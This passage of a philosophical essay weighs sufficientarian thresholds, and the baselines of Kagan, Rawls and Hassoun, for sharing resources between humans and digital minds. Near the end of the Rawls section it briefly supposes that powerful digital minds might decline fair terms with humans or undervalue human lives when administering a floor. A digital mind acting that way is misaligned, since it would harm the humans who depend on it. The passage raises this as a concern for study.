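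The headcount rule is simpler. Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, write n(w, θ) for the number of individuals at or above the threshold, and treat w as at least as good as v exactly when

n(w, θ) ≥ n(v, θ).

The headcount rule ignores gains above the threshold, and also gains that leave a person below it. In an example from Alcantud and colleagues, well-being runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is ½. One person has ⅝, another has 0 and everyone else has 1. Moving ¼ from the first person to the second leaves them with ⅜ and ¼. The second person is better off and the two are more equal, but the headcount rule ranks this as worse because one fewer person has enough.

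The headcount rule is especially dangerous for humans if helping digital minds takes few resources. Suppose the threshold is 50, and some energy could either raise a starving human from 0 to 50 or raise fifty digital minds from 49 to 50. Under the headcount rule, the energy goes to the digital minds, because fifty of them would reach the threshold instead of one human. With the square root as g, the capped sum rises by about 7.1 if the human gets the energy and by about 3.6 if the digital minds do, so the energy goes to the human.

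### Raising the threshold while digital minds are well off

To see how much well-being digital minds would forgo under a higher threshold, suppose a well-being of 20 means staying alive and healthy, and 80 means eighty good years. Of 1,000 humans, 100 are short of food and have a well-being of 10. Another 300 are healthy but have little to do, and are at 40. The other 600 have work and friends but not much standing, and are at 70. There are also a million digital minds at 90, and the resources needed to raise one human's well-being by 1 could instead raise the digital minds' total by 1,000.

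| Threshold | Humans below it | Units needed to bring them all up to it | Units digital minds forgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 50 | 400 | 7,000 | 7 million |
| 80 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 25 million |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 80 covers ten times as many humans but makes digital minds lose 25 times as much, because the hungriest humans are then owed much more than food. If the loss is spread evenly, each digital mind loses 1 unit at the lowest threshold and 25 at the highest, and would still be very well off.

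Changing the threshold can abruptly reverse the ranking of two options. Suppose a state could either raise the 300 idle humans from 40 to 41 or raise every digital mind from 90 to 1,090. With a threshold of 20, neither option changes the capped sum. Total well-being then breaks the tie in favor of the digital minds, who would gain a billion units compared with the humans' 300. With a threshold of 50, helping the humans adds 300 × (√41 − √40), or about 23.6, to the capped sum, and helping the digital minds adds nothing. The humans therefore take priority, assuming one unit each isn't a trivial gain, even though the digital minds forgo a billion units.

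### When digital minds fall below the threshold

The digital minds considered so far are comfortably above the threshold. But if owners delete their digital minds after short lives, many will have had far less than eighty good years, and copying can keep increasing the number below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 50, all 1,000 humans are at 51, and 10,000 digital minds are at 10. The state can provide 100,000 units of well-being a year. Bringing the digital minds up to 50 would take 400,000 units, so they get the whole budget. After the first year they still need 300,000. Owners then create another 10,000 minds at 10, which raises the need to 700,000. Raising every human to 80 would take 29,000 units, but humans get nothing while any digital mind is below the threshold and could still benefit.

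Humans may not even keep what they have. Suppose one human is at 50 and needs 20 to stay alive and healthy, nine digital minds are at 10, and resources produce the same well-being whoever gets them. With the square root as g, the best distribution is an equal one, so the human gives up 36 units and everyone ends at 14, which is less than she needs. With ninety-nine digital minds, everyone ends at 10.4. Absolute priority protects individuals below the threshold from the claims of those above it, but it does not protect a human from the claims of digital minds who are worse off than she is.

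A floor for humans would have stopped these transfers before she went hungry. Such a floor is what a human keeps whatever the claims of others, while a threshold for all beings is the point where anyone's claim loses its special weight. The difference hardly matters in a society rich enough to bring everyone up to the threshold, but it matters a great deal when there are more badly off digital minds than anyone can help.

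Crisp discusses a smaller version of this problem, in which 1,000 humans are in considerable pain, with a well-being of 6, and a contented dog is at 3. If the threshold is 5, giving the dog better biscuits for life takes priority over relieving the humans' pain. The dog is below the threshold despite being content because, on the main theories of well-being, a dog's life contains less of what makes a life good. Crisp is prepared to take this result seriously, and says he can feel something like pity for contented animals. By the same reasoning, a simple digital mind with little capacity for well-being could be content and still take priority over any human above the threshold, as long as it could receive a nontrivial benefit.

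One way to avoid this is to judge how well a being is doing against the lives its psychological capacities allow. Jeff McMahan calls this the being's fortune, and by that measure a contented dog is not unfortunate. Kagan instead lets the threshold rise with moral status. Crisp mentions McMahan's proposal but suspects it is unnecessary, since a spectator might feel compassion for a dog because its capacities are so limited.

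Another way is to restrict which minds come into existence. Cato notes that minimizing the number of individuals below the threshold is the same as maximizing the number above it only when the population is fixed. If a firm creates ten digital minds and nine of them have enough, there are nine more above the threshold but also one more below. A state that wanted as few as possible below would have a strong reason to stop the firm, and this would protect humans from an endless supply of new claims. With Crisp's threshold, though, the state would also have to oppose creating a mind that could expect sixty excellent years, because sixty is below the threshold. With a survival threshold, it would only have to oppose creating minds that couldn't be kept in working order.

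### Objections to a low or a high threshold

Some critics think a threshold allows unfair inequalities among people who have enough. Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, reports Casal's objection that even when everyone has enough, it seems deeply unfair for some to get contacts and opportunities merely because they were born into a wealthy family. Knight adds his own case against Crisp. Two people are at 999 and 1,000, and the first is behind only because someone, now dead, discriminated against her on grounds of race. Knight thinks she should get any unit there is to give away, but on Crisp's view she has no more claim to it than the other person.

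This objection has more force against a low threshold. If survival is enough, a woman who is healthy, idle and ignored has no special claim to work or to a say in public life, whereas the inequalities that remain above a threshold of eighty good years are between people whose lives go well. Sufficientarians can reply that equality or priority for the worse off applies once everyone has enough, and Knight accepts that this answers the objection. But the reply would help humans little in a world that kept producing badly off digital minds, because some minds would always have less than enough and the second principle would never apply.

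Casal and others also object to rules that put someone just short of having enough ahead of someone much worse off. Under the headcount rule with a threshold of 80, a human at 79 who would gain 1 unit takes priority over a human at 10 who would gain 60. A lower threshold reduces this problem. With a threshold of 20, no one would be denied a gain of 60 in this way, because a gain that large would take anyone past the threshold. Crisp avoids the problem by giving more weight to those further below the threshold, but that weighting also pulled the human down to 14 in the example with nine digital minds.

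Any particular threshold may also be arbitrary. Casal finds it surprising that sufficientarians attach so much importance to a threshold when they are so unsure where it lies. Crisp places it where a compassionate spectator would stop feeling compassion, but two compassionate people could easily disagree about whether sixty good years are enough. The worry seems more serious for a high threshold, because nothing separates seventy-nine good years from eighty in the way that starvation and disease roughly mark the threshold for survival.

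People could choose the threshold by voting. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, complain that the literature offers little guidance on how to choose one. They show that suitable voting rules exist, including simple majority rule when the number of voters is odd. Under these rules, nobody can gain by misstating her preferences, provided each voter likes a threshold less the further it is from her favourite. When the options lie on a single scale, majority rule selects the middle voter's favourite. But if digital minds can vote and greatly outnumber humans, the middle voter will probably be a digital mind, and humans will have little influence over how much counts as enough.

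Cato accepts a range of thresholds and calls one distribution better than another only if it is better at every threshold in the range. Suppose the range runs from 10 to 50, and a digital mind would have to fall from 10,000 to 100 to help a human. If we use the capped sum, raising the human from 9 to 11 is an improvement at every threshold. Raising her from 40 to 41 makes no difference at a threshold of 10, so neither distribution counts as better. A human below the whole range therefore keeps her absolute priority over a digital mind that stays above it. But the view does not settle whether someone who already has enough to live on is owed anything more.

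### Whether absolute priority demands too much

Knight's main complaint is that absolute priority overrides everything else that matters in distribution. He has four cases, all with a threshold of 100.

| What absolute priority neglects | Distribution Knight prefers | Distribution absolute priority requires |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefit | One person at 200, one at 99 | Both at 100 |
| Number of people who benefit | Ten people at 200, one at 99 | All eleven at 100 |
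| Responsibility and desert | "Saints" at 200, "sinners" at 99 | "Saints" at 100, "sinners" at 200 |
| Distribution above the threshold | Two people at 200, one at 99 | One at 300, two at 100 |

The saints and sinners have equal abilities, but the saints work hard in useful jobs while the sinners waste their talents or burn down their own houses. In every case, one unit for each person just below the threshold outweighs a large loss or an unfair distribution elsewhere.

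Crisp could say that one unit is trivial and so has no absolute priority. But as Knight points out, some very slightly larger benefit would then count as nontrivial and would outweigh everything above the threshold. Another defence is that adding up small benefits lets treats for many people outweigh relief for a few in misery, as in the chocolates example. Knight replies that ordinary practice often allows such trade-offs. He imagines an airport whose new terminal would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and nicer surroundings. A handful of builders would probably be seriously injured building it, but nobody would be if the old terminal were repaired instead. Knight thinks it would be right to build the new terminal, even though the injuries would take some people below the threshold.

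The airport case is a problem even for a survival threshold, because construction can kill people. A defender of an absolute survival floor can reply that it guarantees provision, including medical care for an injured builder, but doesn't rule out every risk. This seems sensible, though such a guarantee is weaker than the priority Crisp describes.

Otherwise the charge of excess is much stronger against a high threshold. Many people would accept that a million digital minds should forgo large gains so that a human doesn't starve, but far fewer would accept it so that a human with 79 good years could have an eightieth. Responsibility also matters more with a high threshold, because a guarantee of flourishing would entitle someone to a fresh start each time she threw away a good career. Digital copying adds a different problem of responsibility. A person who deliberately makes a million short-lived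 copies creates a million claims that outrank those of everyone above the threshold, and the copies are not to blame. Holding their maker liable would be fairer than ignoring the copies, but she might not be able to pay.

Knight's alternative, weighted sufficientarianism, replaces absolute priority with weighted priority, but too large a weight can still produce the result Knight wanted to avoid. In a crude version, a unit counts 101 times as much below a threshold of 100 as above it. Lowering one person from 200 to 100 then loses 100 units of weighted value, while raising another from 99 to 100 gains 101, so the theory still favours having both at 100.

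The same weight may be far too small for humans competing with super-beneficiaries, since it protects a human only against beings less than 101 times as efficient as she is. A larger weight would protect her against more efficient beings, but it would make the theory harder to distinguish from absolute priority in disputes between humans.

### More than one threshold

A theory with several thresholds can give benefits different weights at different levels. Benbaji, in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, requires only "at least some priority" for badly off people over well-off ones. Cato describes Benbaji's theory as one where the weight of a benefit changes at each of several thresholds and is never absolute. In *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, Benbaji also denies that the worse off of two people below the threshold must always have some priority. This could help the human who shares resources with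 nine worse-off digital minds, since she would not have to give up what she has just because they are worse off. But without absolute priority, even her food could go to digital minds if they would gain enough from it.

Robert Huseby, who also uses two thresholds, is more demanding. In a 2010 article that Knight quotes, Huseby gives people below the upper threshold absolute priority over people above it, and understands having enough in terms of contentment. Digital minds might do well by this standard, because an engineer could make them content with very little. Copying would then create few urgent claims, and more of the priority would go to humans, who are harder to satisfy. Huseby also thinks contentment may be more difficult when many others are much better off. Humans living among super-beneficiaries might therefore need more and more to be content, and digital minds would have to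 give up the resources this required.

Casal's version comes closest to combining the two floors, but it guarantees only the survival floor. Cato quotes her as giving absolute priority to people below a low threshold, and "some priority" after that until they pass a higher one. Take the earlier 1,000 humans with thresholds of 20 and 80, and suppose a benefit between the two counts 100 times as much as one above 80. The 100 hungry humans get the 1,000 units they need to reach 20, whatever the digital minds could do with the resources. Bringing every human to 80 would take another 24,000 units. If digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient, those resources go to them. If they are only 50 times as efficient, the humans get the resources and the digital minds forgo 1.2 million units.

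Cholewa, in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, also proposes two thresholds after re-examining Crisp's case. Nielsen, in *Tilstrækkelighed og retfærdig fordeling*, calls a theory horizontal if it sets separate thresholds for different areas of life. Such a theory could give absolute priority to the thresholds for food and medicine and finite weight to those for work and social standing. Giving every threshold absolute priority would be risky. Martha Nussbaum, for example, lists ten central capabilities that everyone should have, and Knight objects that on theories of this kind the smallest shortfall in any one capability justifies forgoing benefits of any size.

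Even with two thresholds, a human isn't guaranteed survival if the lower one covers every being. A digital mind whose owner is about to delete it may be as far below that threshold as a starving human, and much cheaper to save. As with a basic income, the state could be sure of feeding the human only by limiting copying or by putting her survival ahead of equally urgent claims. Crisp's compassionate spectator, who gives no special weight to members of any species, would have no reason to put her first.

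## Kagan's baselines that rise with moral status

Crisp's single threshold for every being can put a contented dog ahead of a human in pain. In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Shelly Kagan avoids this by giving each being its own baseline, set at what counts as a decent life for a being of its moral status. A mouse's baseline is therefore much lower than a person's. This works well for humans as long as no other being has a higher moral status. If some digital minds did, the same reasoning would give them a higher baseline, and their claims might then be more pressing than a hungry human's.

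### The argument from distribution

Kagan's opponents are unitarians, who think all beings that matter morally have the same moral status, so similar interests count equally whoever has them. A unitarian can still say a rescuer should save a drowning human before a drowning mouse, because the human has much more well-being to lose. But this implies that mice are much worse off than humans, which Kagan thinks creates a problem for unitarians, according to Crummett (2021) in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*.

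Nearly everyone would be appalled by a society in which a few people live ordinary human lives and everyone else has as little well-being as a mouse. If mice have the same moral status as people, the actual world is just as bad. On that assumption, an egalitarian should object to the gap between people and mice, and a prioritarian should favour mice because they are worse off. Someone who thinks well-being should match desert should ask whether mice deserve so little. A sufficientarian whose only threshold is a decent human life should conclude that every mouse is far below it and has a pressing claim to help. Kagan thinks governments would then have to shift resources from people to mice, birds and frogs, perhaps by leaving out expensive cheese for the mice, and he finds this absurd.

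Crummett replies that unitarians needn't favor helping mice over helping people. Human minds are probably capable of worse suffering as well as greater happiness, so the worst-off humans may be worse off than any mouse. Humans also tend to gain more from help, and unless the worse off have absolute priority, a large gain for someone better off can outweigh a tiny gain for someone worse off. He therefore takes Kagan's argument to rest on the more modest claim that the gap in well-being between people and mice isn't seriously objectionable in itself, an intuition he shares.

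Kagan sees no reason why distribution should matter among people but not among animals. He therefore makes the baseline depend on moral status, which in turn depends mainly on psychological capacities. Suppose a decent life takes a well-being of 50 for a person and 2 for a mouse. With one threshold of 50, a thriving mouse at 3 is 47 short, while a struggling person at 30 is 20 short. With separate baselines, the person is still 20 short, but the mouse has more than enough. A mouse at 1 has a small claim because it is 1 short of its own baseline.

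Capacities determine which beings have higher baselines, but not how high any baseline is. Kagan denies that the human baseline could be the average human life, since everyone might be living badly or very well. He suggests that a life is good enough if it reasonably meets a person's basic needs, but concedes that this leaves open what reasonably meeting them involves. The floor could be survival or flourishing, depending on what counts as a basic need.

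### Humans in the place of the mice

Neither Kagan nor Crummett extends this argument upwards to digital minds. On the scale used earlier for Crisp's view, 20 means staying alive and healthy and 80 means eighty good years. Suppose some digital minds have much richer capacities than humans, so that one in secure working order has a well-being of 200 and a flourishing one has 800. The table gives the shortfall of four individuals, whose well-being is in brackets, under five arrangements.

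| Arrangement | Hungry human (10) | Idle human (40) | Failing digital mind (150) | Secure digital mind (500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 80, as on Crisp's view | 70 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| One threshold of 200 | 190 | 160 | 50 | 0 |
| One threshold of 800 | 790 | 760 | 650 | 300 |
| Survival baselines of 20 and 200 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Flourishing baselines of 80 and 800 | 70 | 40 | 650 | 300 |

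With any single threshold, both humans are further from having enough than either digital mind, so they take priority on views that favour whoever is furthest below. No human ever reaches a threshold of 200 or 800, so humans would still have a claim to more after eighty good years, and both a survival floor and a flourishing floor would be fairly safe. But a digital mind in agony might fall to −500 if its capacity for suffering matched its capacity for happiness. That is lower than any human could go, so the digital mind would then take priority.

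Digital minds lose a lot of well-being under this approach. Suppose, as before, that giving a human one unit of well-being takes 1,000 units from digital minds in total, and that no human can rise above 100. With survival baselines, the idle human has no claim. With flourishing baselines, raising her from 40 to 80 takes 40,000 units from digital minds. With a single threshold of 200 or 800, her claim continues until she reaches 100, which takes 60,000 units, and even then she counts as badly off. It seems wrong that a human with eighty good years behind her should have a stronger claim than a digital mind whose life falls well short of what it could be. Like the cheese example, this is a reason to prefer separate baselines, but it doesn't show that the human baseline should be low.

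Separate baselines reverse the ranking. The failing digital mind is 50 short of secure working order, while the hungry human is only 10 short of staying healthy. As Crummett presents Kagan's account, a being's situation is more objectionable the further it is below its own baseline, so the digital mind takes priority. Even a human with a well-being of 0 would be only 20 short, and any digital mind below 180 would take priority over her. So a survival baseline doesn't by itself make a human's survival secure. Raising the baselines to flourishing widens the imbalance, because each human's baseline rises by 60 and each digital mind's by 600.

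One could instead measure shortfalls as proportions of the baseline. The hungry human has half of what survival takes and the failing digital mind has three-quarters, so the human comes first. With flourishing baselines, the order is the hungry human, the failing digital mind, the idle human and then the secure digital mind, which seems about right. But this brings back a version of Kagan's problem with mice. A mouse at 1 has half of its baseline of 2, and a person at 30 has 60 per cent of hers, so the mouse would come before the person. Giving more weight to beings of higher status would put the person first again, but it would also strengthen digital minds' claims against humans. It's hard to find a rule that lets humans outrank mice without letting superior digital minds outrank humans.

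Which of the two baselines a mind has depends on its psychological capacities, not on whether it is human or digital. An exact emulation of a woman's brain would share her baseline because it has her capacities. *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan's overview of the book, describes a similar case, in which a supervitamin turns a golden retriever into a person who writes poetry and plans for next summer. The dog should then have the same status as any other person. Only minds with much greater capacities than humans would have the higher baseline, however many ordinary digital minds there were.

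### Elves, mice and Greenland sharks

In many fantasy stories, elves live for centuries but have roughly human minds and, on Kagan's view, roughly human moral status. Crummett points out that humans in these stories are far worse off because they die much younger, and that on egalitarian, prioritarian and desert-based principles society should therefore discriminate heavily in their favour. Few readers think it should. An elf could use Kagan's reasoning to conclude that humans must have a lower moral status than elves, which is plainly a bad argument. Crummett thinks the argument about mice has the same weakness.

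He attributes the intuition about elves to people's tendency to discount inequalities that nature causes. The gap in life expectancy between Black and white Americans is objectionable because racism causes it, whereas a gap between people with good and bad genes seems more like bad luck. Kagan's main argument against unitarianism fails whether or not this tendency is justified. If it is, as social egalitarians such as Elizabeth Anderson think, unitarians can say that the gap between people and mice is natural and so not objectionable. If it isn't, as luck egalitarians think, the intuition about elves is mistaken, and the intuition about mice may be too.

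An emulation that kept its human psychology for a thousand years would be much like an elf, except that its long life wouldn't be natural. Engineers would decide how long it could run, and governments and markets would determine whether energy went to it or to humans. Someone who didn't mind that humans naturally die at eighty could still object to a society that let them die at sixty to keep emulations running.

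Crummett quotes Anderson's discussion of the film *Amadeus*, in which Salieri resents Mozart's greater talent. She reports that her teacher, John Rawls, thought this was mere envy, which has no claim on justice. By the same reasoning, humans couldn't complain just because digital minds were happier or more gifted. But on Anderson's view, they could complain if digital minds used those advantages to dominate them, as Crummett notes long-lived elves might do. This is a reason to guarantee humans some social standing wherever their baseline lies.

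For readers who distrust imaginary cases, Crummett compares mice with Greenland sharks. The sharks live an estimated 300 to 500 years, and mice live a year or two. He supposes that their psychological capacities are about equal, though he admits nobody really knows. If a zookeeper could improve the habitat of only one species, and the sharks would benefit much more, few people would see the mice's shorter lives as a strong reason to help the mice instead. Kagan's hierarchy can't explain this, because the two animals would have the same status.

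A sufficientarian has a simple explanation, which is that mice, sharks, humans and elves can all reach their baselines. One of Crummett's two worries about this explanation is that it would make Kagan's argument work only for sufficientarians, when Kagan meant it to work with any distributive principle. This worry matters little to someone who already accepts a threshold.

The other worry is more serious, because it concerns how anyone knows where the human baseline is. Elves would see death at eighty as humans see the death of a child, while humans usually think eighty years is enough. But elves and humans have the same capacities, so on Kagan's view they have the same baseline, and they can't both be right. A species with human minds and much shorter lives would probably think its oldest members had lived long enough. People seem to judge what makes a life good enough by the lifespan they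 are used to, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that lifespan matched the one their capacities required. More capable animals tend to live longer, but the true baseline could still be higher than any animal reaches.

So the human baseline could be much higher or much lower than it seems. If a good enough life takes three hundred years, every human falls short, and a flourishing floor would have to include extensive research into ageing. If thirty years are enough, most people who die in middle age have lived long enough. Crummett's doubt is less damaging to a survival floor. It leaves unclear how many years of food and medicine people are owed, but we can tell that a starving person is badly off without knowing how long an ideal life lasts.

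The same habit could lead people to accept too little for digital minds. If companies ran human-like minds for a month and then deleted them, customers might come to think of a month as a full life for such a mind. On Kagan's view the customers would be wrong, because the baseline depends on a mind's capacities, including those it could still develop. If digital minds seemed content with so little, people could think the human floor took little from them, when it might be depriving them of most of a decent life.

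### Whether to trust judgements about status

Kagan's argument begins from a judgement humans make about beings below them. Elmore (2022), in *Review of How to Count Animals, more or less*, reports that the philosopher Jeff Sebo thinks Kagan relies too much on intuitions about simple, idealised cases. People tend to underestimate what animals can think and feel. They are also biased towards their own species, and may resist giving animals a higher status because they would then have to change how they live so much. Sebo would rather start from general principles, and he thinks humans and animals have equal moral status.

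Kagan accepts part of this. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* he says that most people left to themselves would rank animals far too low, and he calls the way humans treat them a moral horror. Sebo thinks that ranking every animal somewhat higher than seems right isn't enough to correct for this bias, because people would use the same biased intuitions to decide how much higher to rank them.

Elmore defends Kagan by arguing that a careful philosopher may have overcome a bias even if it is common. He adds that Kagan could make the same charge against animal ethics, which has its own entrenched assumptions against hierarchy. This defense is reasonable, but it gives no independent reason to think that Kagan's intuitions are accurate.

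Kagan also argues more abstractly that the features that make a being matter morally come in degrees, and that unless something special prevents it, a being with more of them should count for more. Sebo could question the second step, but it doesn't depend on how anyone feels about a particular species. The argument also applies unchanged to beings above humans, and Kagan describes the possibility of such "superior beings" as humbling but not unacceptable.

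Humans benefit from a hierarchy of moral status when they are compared with mice, but they would lose a great deal if digital minds ranked above them. Someone who finds hierarchy obvious in the first case and outrageous in the second should suspect that self-interest explains the difference. Digital minds deciding how much to leave for humans might have the opposite bias, and underestimate what a life with work and friends is worth to a creature much simpler than themselves.

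Kagan suggests that his hierarchy would probably have only a few levels, perhaps half a dozen, with a few more if superior beings turn up. He thinks moral rules have to suit agents with limited knowledge and motivation, who would make too many mistakes if they had to tell dozens of levels apart. All normal adult humans would then share one level, and so the same baseline, despite their different abilities.

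That equality depends partly on who applies the rules. Kagan allows that more perceptive agents could use more levels, though he thinks even two or three times as many would be very unlikely to divide normal adults. Digital minds might be able to distinguish thousands of levels. If they ran the system that provided the floor, they might give a quick-witted human a higher baseline than a slower one. Kagan doesn't discuss this case, but someone who wants every human to have the same floor shouldn't rely on the administrators being unable to draw finer distinctions.

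### Whether anything can rank above a person

Many philosophers think that moral status stops rising once a being is a person. Rawls gives one of the best-known accounts of why. He thinks people are equal because they have two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. Some people are much better than others at judging what is fair, which may suit them to being judges but gives them no greater claim on society. To count as equals, people need the two powers only to the "requisite minimum degree" for full social cooperation. Rawls compares this to being inside a circle, where a point near the centre is no more inside than a point near the edge.

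Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, apply this account to AI. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system without feelings could in principle be a person, though they don't think any current system qualifies. They reject grading persons by degree of sentience, which they say would amount to a caste system, and point out that humans would no longer rank highest if AI systems could become more sentient than humans. On Rawls's view, a digital mind with a brilliant sense of justice would also be an equal. Super-patients would be impossible, at least if moral status in politics depends only on the two powers.

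This would also weaken the case for giving most resources to super-beneficiaries. For Rawls, the weight of a citizen's claim depends on her needs as a citizen, not on the strength of her desires. A just society distributes rights, opportunities and income regardless of how much pleasure each citizen gets from them. A digital mind that would enjoy a unit of energy a thousand times as much as a human would have no stronger claim to it on that ground. Rawls's account therefore protects humans much better than simply denying that digital minds can have higher status.

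It also suggests a floor above survival but somewhat short of full flourishing. A woman who is healthy, fed and idle has the capacity to form a plan of life, but she may lack the education, money or opportunities to pursue one. If citizens need these things to use their two powers, she is owed them. She isn't owed a plan that succeeds or work she finds meaningful, because the state doesn't assess how well her life feels to her.

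Artificial persons would be entitled to an equivalent floor, though not necessarily to the same goods. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that an AI system has no use for health care but might need hardware maintenance. They think existing principles of justice couldn't simply carry over to such different persons, and they leave open how many votes a system should have if it can copy itself and merge with its copies. But on their view, it would be very hard to defend a human floor that reserved public office for humans or denied votes to all artificial persons. Short-lived minds are the most likely to fall outside these duties, because Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that a system lasting only minutes could be a person at all.

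Kagan doubts that status could rise with capacities throughout the animal kingdom and then stop rising at exactly the range humans occupy. Floris and Timmer (2025), in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, raise a related objection to any such threshold. If a being needs a capacity to degree 5 to count as a person, a being at 4.9 is almost the same but has a lower status. Physics can explain why water freezes at one temperature rather than slightly above it, but nothing comparable explains why personhood begins at 5. Calling the threshold vague doesn't help, because the vague region has edges too. Saying that any degree of autonomy is enough doesn't help much either, because it is unclear what even a minimal degree consists in.

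Howells-Whitaker and Lazar have a partial answer, because they place the threshold where a being becomes able to cooperate with others on fair terms. That explains its rough position, though not its exact one. It also answers Kagan, because a genius is no more a participant in the scheme than anyone else who can keep to fair terms. But a reason for the threshold's rough position may not justify a large difference in status between beings on either side of it.

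Floris and Timmer conclude that crossing the threshold of personhood can make only a moderate difference to moral status. They imagine a scale with a dolphin at 4, a three-year-old child at 6 and an adult at 10, where personhood begins at 5. If the child and the adult have equal status, the dolphin's status can't be much lower. If the adult has far higher status than the dolphin because she is so far above the threshold, she must also have higher status than the child. They think hardly anyone would accept that, so they give up the idea that persons are greatly superior to other animals.

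This reasoning supports the claims of humans against those of superior digital minds. Anyone who says that a digital mind at 100 counts for much more than an adult at 10 has to explain why the adult doesn't count for more than the child at 6. Kagan could say that a gap of 90 is large enough to form a new level and a gap of 4 is not. But there could be digital minds at every point between 10 and 100, so each boundary between levels would separate two nearly identical minds.

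The same reasoning weakens human priority over digital minds just short of personhood. Suppose a human's interests count twice as much as theirs, the sort of moderate priority Floris and Timmer have in mind. Three such minds facing deletion would then outweigh one human facing starvation, if continued life mattered as much to each mind as to the human and the minds' claims could be added together. Even a survival floor would therefore need support beyond the higher status of persons, such as a rule that nobody may take what a person needs to live for the sake of a larger total.

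Equal status might not be enough to persuade powerful digital minds to provide the floor. Rawls assumed that people cooperate because they are roughly equal in power, vulnerable to one another and short of resources. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that this would hold for artificial persons, who could copy themselves, survive indefinitely and live on computing power and energy. They could understand fair terms and still have little to gain from agreeing to them. Humans would then have to rely on digital minds' sense of justice.

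## Hassoun's minimally good life

Kagan suggests that a human life is good enough if it reasonably meets a person's basic needs, but he doesn't settle what that involves. Nicole Hassoun, a political philosopher at Binghamton University, has proposed a way to work it out. In *Sufficiency and the Minimally Good Life*, Hassoun (2021) complains that few sufficientarians have properly explained where their threshold lies, and that existing accounts give policymakers too little guidance. Her own threshold is a minimally good life, which is more than survival but much less than a life in which everything goes well. In her 2024 book, *A Minimally Good Life*, she argues that people must help one another reach it, as long as they can still live well enough themselves.

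### Six conditions and an idle woman

Hassoun divides the account into six parts on her project page at Happiness and Well-Being. A woman with only a survival floor, for example, is fed, housed and healthy, but has nothing to do and nothing to learn.

First, she needs an adequate range of options, which means more than a single jigsaw puzzle. Second, the range has to be of fundamental conditions, presumably broad things like schooling and freedom of movement rather than a particular job or book. Third, these conditions must be necessary for a minimally good life, or "perhaps important" to it. The qualification could matter because very little is strictly necessary. A library would be important to the woman, but she could still learn something from her neighbours without one. Fourth, the conditions must let her secure the good things in life, which suggests that a lucky week of interesting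 company wouldn't be enough.

The fifth part lists those good things, which include meaningful pursuits, relationships, pleasures, knowledge, appreciation and worthwhile activities. The woman may have friends and enjoy her meals, but she has no pursuits and little chance to gain knowledge. Food and housing aren't on the list, although people need them to get most of the things that are. A survival floor therefore gives her the means to a minimally good life but leaves out many of the good things that make it up.

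The last part of the account sets how much of these goods is enough. Hassoun imagines a judge who is reasonable, cares about the person concerned, and is free from coercion and constraint. Enough is the least that this judge would think anyone could justifiably hope for. Each quality seems to guard against a different mistake. Someone who didn't care about the woman might think food and shelter were plenty, a doting parent might unreasonably demand a brilliant career for her, and someone who had spent a lifetime in prison might have learned to ask for very little. It is hard to believe that a judge with all three qualities would accept sixty idle years as enough for the woman, but such a judge probably wouldn't insist that her projects succeed or that many people admire her.

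Hassoun offers two ways of applying this standard. One is to imagine being the other person. In a Binghamton University article, she asks what she would need to be okay "as that person, with that psychology or history or circumstances". The news site YubaNet also reports the suggestion that people may need things they think they don't, so the person's own opinion isn't final. The other way is to think about someone we know almost nothing about, such as a newborn baby, and ask what they will need.

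Thinking about a baby can lead to a different guaranteed minimum than imagining life as one particular woman. Nobody knows whether a baby will grow up to love music or hate company, so the first approach favours a standard package with plenty of options. The second might favour a workshop and two good friends. The standard package is easier for a government to provide, but it includes a lot that any one person will never use, and digital minds would have to do without the resources that went into it.

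Hassoun's floor is fairly high, but the limit on what people must give up means that it isn't guaranteed in a crowded world. Suppose survival takes 20 units a year for a human, and a minimally good life takes 100 for a human and 5 for a digital mind. If 1,000 digital minds have 8 units each, they can spare 3,000 in total, enough to raise 37 humans from survival to a minimally good life. If copying then leaves every digital mind with exactly 5 units, they can spare nothing, and Hassoun's principle no longer requires them to raise any human above survival, or even to keep one alive.

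That calculation assumes the duty applies to digital minds. Hassoun bases the duty on concern for our common humanity, which digital minds don't obviously share. The test of imagining another's life fits them better, at least if their minds are like ours. A person could probably imagine what an emulation of her sister would need. But she would have little idea of the needs of a mind that has no body, had no childhood and holds several thousand conversations at once, and she might easily set its standard far too low or too high.

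### Davies's dilemma

Sufficientarians often look for goods that every human needs, since a universal need seems less arbitrary than a chosen number. Ben Davies (2023), in *What Do 'Humans' Need?*, argues that this leads to a dilemma. Everyone needs oxygen and a minimum of calories, so bare subsistence is a universal threshold. But it puts the idle woman in the same category as a billionaire, because neither is at risk of starving, and it treats everything they have beyond subsistence as a luxury.

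Most sufficientarians therefore set the floor higher, often at autonomy, which includes the capacity to form a plan of life and pursue it. This would explain why the idle woman doesn't have enough. But some people with severe cognitive disabilities can't form long-term plans, however much help they get. Davies stresses that this is not true of most disabled people, many of whom value their independence highly. He is concerned with a small group who can still live well, for example because they are happy or have loving relationships.

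A theory that makes autonomy part of every good enough life implies that these people can't have one. Davies thinks this is false, and also dangerous, because doctors who believed it might put such patients last when they couldn't treat everyone. A sufficientarian could reply that society should still move people as close to the threshold as possible. But autonomy was chosen because crossing that threshold makes a large moral difference. It isn't clear why getting slightly nearer would help someone who can never cross it.

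Defining "enough" as freedom from pressure and obstacles has the opposite problem. A highly dependent person might face no pressure and still live terribly because nobody gives her the support she needs.

Davies gives up the assumption that a need must be universal to count as basic. People who are capable of autonomy don't have enough without it. Others may need affection, comfort and good care instead. This seems right, and it means that a human floor can't guarantee the same things to everyone. It also makes it harder to reserve the floor for humans, since a digital mind capable of planning its life would need autonomy too.

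The dilemma is less of a problem for Hassoun than for theories that require everyone to have autonomy. Davies notes that Hassoun calls autonomy necessary only for most people, and her test of imagining a particular person's life can take into account a disability that we would miss if we thought about an unknown baby.

### Contentment and tolerability

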